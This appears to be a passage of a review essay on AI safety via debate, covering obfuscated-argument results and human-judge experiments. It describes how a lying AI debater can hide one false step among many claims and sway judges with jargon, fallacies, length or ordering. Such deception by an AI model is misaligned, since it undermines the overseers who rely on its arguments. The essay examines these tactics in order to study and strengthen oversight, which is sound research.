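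Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than finding the factors. But it does show why asking for more detail may not help. In their more general version, which uses formal logic, the liar defends a false conclusion F by choosing any statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then claiming that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, since a true A cannot imply something false. The liar can split each claim in two again in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so an honest debater who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

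In physics, the liar does this with ordinary claims that an honest person might plausibly make. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. A judge couldn't tell these arguments from honest ones by how they looked. Two of Barnes and Christiano's arguments already had about 30 steps each with less than half written out, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that debate might be trustworthy only when an argument is small enough to search for mistakes, or when its conclusion would hold even if many steps were wrong.

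Irving's black swan example from April 2019 was an early version of the same problem, and he had noted that debating whether the answer could be found would help only sometimes. Barnes and Christiano credited him and others with raising the issue years earlier. They added that a liar could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language and on questions that don't involve searching for rare objects.

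Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a "slightly strong word" for what the team had done, and that they had not robustly shown that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. When a reader of the 2020 report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she replied that the team had not tested this systematically. The team's work is good evidence that the problem exists, but poor evidence of how often a skilled honest debater would lose because of it.

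Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since taken up the problem in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025), which proposes a protocol meant to reward honesty even when the honest AI has no more computing power than its opponent. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post summarising the work, the protocol is useful only if arguments do not depend on tiny changes in estimated probabilities. The honest physics arguments from 2020, with their 99% steps, look close to the kind this condition excludes.

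### What the experiments left out

Irving later claimed that the human experiments were ahead of theory here, which seems basically right, though a little generous given his own slides. Theorists had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and knew that real ones would fall short, but it was the experiments, in which people debated questions such as one about icebergs, that suggested a liar could exploit this shortfall on everyday questions. The experiments therefore did what human stand-ins were meant to do, which was to reveal problems before AI systems could argue well enough to reveal them.

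The team also kept the 2019 paper's central question, whether the *winning* strategy is honest. Having a few people look for better ways to lie will probably reveal more about that than a large study of unpractised debaters.

But obfuscated arguments are a problem with debaters, because neither side can find the false step. Even a perfectly rational and unbiased judge would have no basis for deciding. The finding is therefore little evidence of whether people are good enough to judge debates, which is what Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out. The OpenAI team worked seriously on one of the paper's seven questions about judges, how to restrict debate to make it easier to judge. The screening test touched on another, how to tell good judges from bad. The team did not study whether judging ability carries over between subjects, whether training improves it, or whether groups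 do better than individuals.

OpenAI's researchers also assumed much about how people would behave instead of testing it. Under the rules, judges were to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and Barnes said in 2021 that the work had assumed judges would follow instructions as written. She gave the example of a debater who ignores the question and tells the judge that choosing the other side will make them suffer horribly. She thought researchers would need to study real people's behavior more closely, for debate and for many other alignment methods. So in practice, a project that began as a call for social science had become one about designing rules, even though the team included a psychologist.

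In the 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano wrote that the problem of when to trust what a model has learned from data was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research". A physicist may know from long experience that energy arguments work better than adding up forces, but have no short chain of reasoning to offer a judge, and a model's intuitions could be similar. People playing the part of the model wouldn't reveal much about such intuitions. The remark applied to this narrower problem, not to human experiments in general, and Barnes said she would be excited to see others run systematic experiments on obfuscated arguments. By the time of the interview with Filan, she had stopped working on debate, and Christiano had left OpenAI and was starting his own research organisation.

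## Whether people judge debates well enough

How well real people judge is a separate problem from obfuscated arguments, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* divided it into seven questions:

1. How well does a person picked at random, with no training, judge debates?
2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does someone who judges well in one subject also judge well in others?
4. Can training make people better judges?
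5. What kinds of question do people answer more reliably?
6. Would restrictions on the debaters make debates easier to judge?
7. Do people judge better in groups?

Irving and Askell wanted a way to tell good judges from bad without knowing the correct answers, since debate is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked. They also distinguished judging ability from knowledge, and hoped that skill at weighing arguments might carry over to new subjects even though expertise often doesn't.

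"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" cites Condorcet's jury theorem for groups of judges. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With seven people, it is right 71% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is less often than a single judge.

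Tetlock's superforecasters inspired the hope for "superjudges". Their skill came from particular habits of thought and improved with practice and teamwork. If judging is similar, developers could find or train judges, or form teams of them, good enough that honesty is a debater's best strategy. But forecasters have a big advantage over judges, because events eventually show who was right.

By late 2026, researchers had measured untrained judges several times and had some results on groups, on confidence as a sign of a good verdict, and on the debaters' style of argument. They had almost no evidence on training or on whether ability carries over between subjects, the two things a search for superjudges would most need. The evidence on different kinds of question comes mostly from comparing separate studies that differ in many other ways.

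### Debates about a hidden story

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with longer debates between people. The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not, and they could show the judge quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the team had hired half of New York University's debate team.

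The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, used the same kind of task with AI debaters. Human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 verdicts (17%) across debate and consultancy, and did better than AI judges in every format. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which one would hope to see above the judge threshold.

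Many of the mistakes in these debates began with the honest debater's poor use of evidence. Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong verdicts in debate to poorly chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues found that judges often stopped the debate too early, but also that the honest debater could have made better use of the story in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. The choice of judge also seems to matter less in debate than in consultancy, since Khan's judges differed less from one another in debate.

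The hidden story probably accounts for part of this success. An adviser who defends a wrong answer can leave out the passage that disproves it. In a debate, the opponent will quote that passage, and the judge only has to read it. So debate can beat consultancy by giving judges more evidence, without making them better at weighing arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when no information was hidden. Their judges were AI models, so the result doesn't settle whether people judge debates well enough.

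A hidden text is a reasonable stand-in for what an AI system knows and its judge doesn't. The guaranteed quotations are harder to defend, because in a dispute about whether a new drug is safe, for example, there may be no passage that both sides have to accept and a layperson can understand.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They screened the claims against six of the nine criteria for a good task that Irving and Askell had listed. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, debated each claim with sources to cite, and the judge could question the debaters.

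Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Many of them started out right but had a consultant who argued for the wrong answer, and about 60% of those judges changed their minds. In debate, only about 13% of the mainstream judges who started out right ended up wrong. Sceptics also did better with debate, but by less than five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

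How much this shows depends on the baseline. The session counts imply that judges finished right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. The average was 60% because the experimenters assigned the consultant the false side in about half the sessions. A consultant that defended the truth 70% of the time would have matched debate. Elasky and colleagues similarly complain that forcing an adviser to defend answers it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak. Still, the fall to 37% is the kind of failure people fear from a persuasive AI, and a system that is usually right could be wrong in the cases that matter most.

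In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported a larger experiment with no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people and tested them on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". Each person chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, while the consultancy group questioned a single AI adviser. Afterwards they chose again. Nobody judged more than one debate, so people could not learn from earlier ones.

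| What people did | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

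The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, and consultancy brought no improvement. But the debate group began below 50%, so if debate had only made people abandon their beliefs and guess, their score would still have risen by almost nine points. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance.

Two other groups also read a debate about their question before discussing it. They gained 11 points and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about ten points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect than the headline 16.

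Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting one belief would change related ones. For example, someone who learns from a debate that the US once restricted supersonic flights might also come to believe that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic aircraft. People got 58.4% of these related questions right, but the margin of error ran from 49% to 67%, so the gain was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would have applied only to beliefs within one topic and would not have shown that a good judge of aviation debates is also a good judge of biology debates.

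The results on confidence are more useful. People who had read a debate on their own question gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Irving and Askell wanted this kind of filter because it needs no answer key. However, raising the threshold to 85 added only one percentage point of accuracy and discarded almost three quarters of the verdicts. Rahman's judges were also overconfident, most of all when they were more than 80% sure, and a debater trained on confident verdicts would presumably learn to make judges confident.

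### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping individual verdicts after the experiment. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with a simple majority, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight. Both gains were significant.

Most of that rise came from the debate, though. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, so weighted voting added about four points and a simple majority about one. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which predicts a gain of only a few points for three independent judges of this ability.

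Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Adding two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, raised accuracy slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. Asking people separately and combining their answers seems better and is cheaper.

One possible reason appeared in panels made up only of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who had the correct answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so judges in the minority were more likely to switch to the correct answer than to give it up. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas,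 it is unclear which change helped.

### Debates written to mislead

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* came out in the same month as Carro's study and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and picked the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: relying on whatever the reader had seen first, logical fallacies, jargon, or sheer length. The side using the technique was sometimes accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the technique's effect from the effect of being right.

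On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None of these was statistically significant on its own, because at most about 80 people saw each technique.

Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge every manipulated debate, and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the manipulating side and none away from it. So 8.6 points is not the effect of an average piece of jargon. But training would select arguments in much the same way, using human verdicts, and a debater trained like that might well move people further.

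A more serious problem is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers made each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's turns and keeping the other side's original turns, so the opponent never told the judge that a piece of jargon was empty or that a conclusion did not follow. Irving and Askell had counted on debaters to point out biases that might mislead the judge, which this experiment did not allow. Such objections might have mattered, because only 30% of participants worked out which side was using a technique, and those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The study is good evidence that style influences judges, but "compromised" is too strong a word for the effect on debate.

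Participants were right only about half the time overall. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attributed this difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who wrote about things like motive. Judges could perhaps be taught to focus on physical evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges, but did not test one.

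### Beating a baseline or being almost always right

Most of these studies count debate as a success if it beats consultancy or the judge's first guess. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* in 2025, Barnes argued for a higher standard. She wanted to know whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply reach the correct answer "with very high reliability". She objected to looking for a significant margin over a baseline because it takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

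Irving agreed with her and said he had recently mentioned the same point to a colleague, Jacob Pfau, as a difference between her OpenAI experiments and some later ones. Earlier in the thread, he had written that the later experiments were too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. Both of them therefore disagree with how most researchers have tested debate since.

The higher standard looks right for training, because if judges reward the false answer in 30% of debates, the debaters can learn what those debates have in common and produce more of them. Comparing debate with a baseline is still useful. Developers have to train their systems somehow, and they can use the comparison to learn whether debate is better than what they would otherwise do.

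Meeting this standard also takes many debates. Twenty correct verdicts in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of almost 14%, and it takes about 300 in a row to rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Rejecting a set of rules is much easier because a handful of failures is enough, and the OpenAI team used its 90% target for this purpose.

By that target, 70% on COVID-19 claims and 58% on unfamiliar technology are poor results. But the judges were recruited online, and Rahman's spent about 11 minutes on each session. Their scores reflect default skill and are weak evidence of what carefully chosen judges could do after weeks of practice. Nobody seems to have tried selecting and training judges that way since 2020.

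### What human debaters are still for

AI systems can now argue in ordinary language, so the original reason for using human debaters no longer applies. Carro and colleagues generated 200 debates with an AI model, and such debates don't contain the unintentional cues that human debaters can give.

AI debaters have a version of the old problem, however, because developers train them to be truthful. Carro's team worried that a model assigned the false statement would drift towards its opponent's position and just word it differently, so they instructed each debater to stick to a consistent line. Neither Carro's team nor Liu's trained the debaters to win, so we can't tell from either study whether the winning strategy is honest.

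AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still recommends human debaters wherever language models are not yet good enough to follow a set of debate rules. Its suggestions include repeating OpenAI's work on cross-examination, which later human experiments, including Michael's, left out. It also suggests that people try prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts, the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, and the first then picks an estimate to attack. Nobody had tested this format in practice when AISI wrote the agenda.

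These formats need many rounds of careful argument. Irving said in June 2026 that AI debates break down after a few turns, which is the best reason to use people instead. This may soon change, because the models are improving quickly.

Human debaters also make failures harder to interpret. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, some of the failures at OpenAI were due to how people debated rather than to the debate format. People are probably most useful now for testing new rules by hand and looking for loopholes, before anyone spends money training models to debate under those rules.

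The need for human judges has not shrunk in the same way. In the 2026 paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, call the psychology of the judgments used to train AI "strikingly under-examined". AISI lists several open questions that it traces back to Irving and Askell. They include whether more time to think improves verdicts enough to justify collecting fewer of them, whether people can tell from an expert's tone whether to trust the expert, and whether they ask the questions that would expose a wrong answer.
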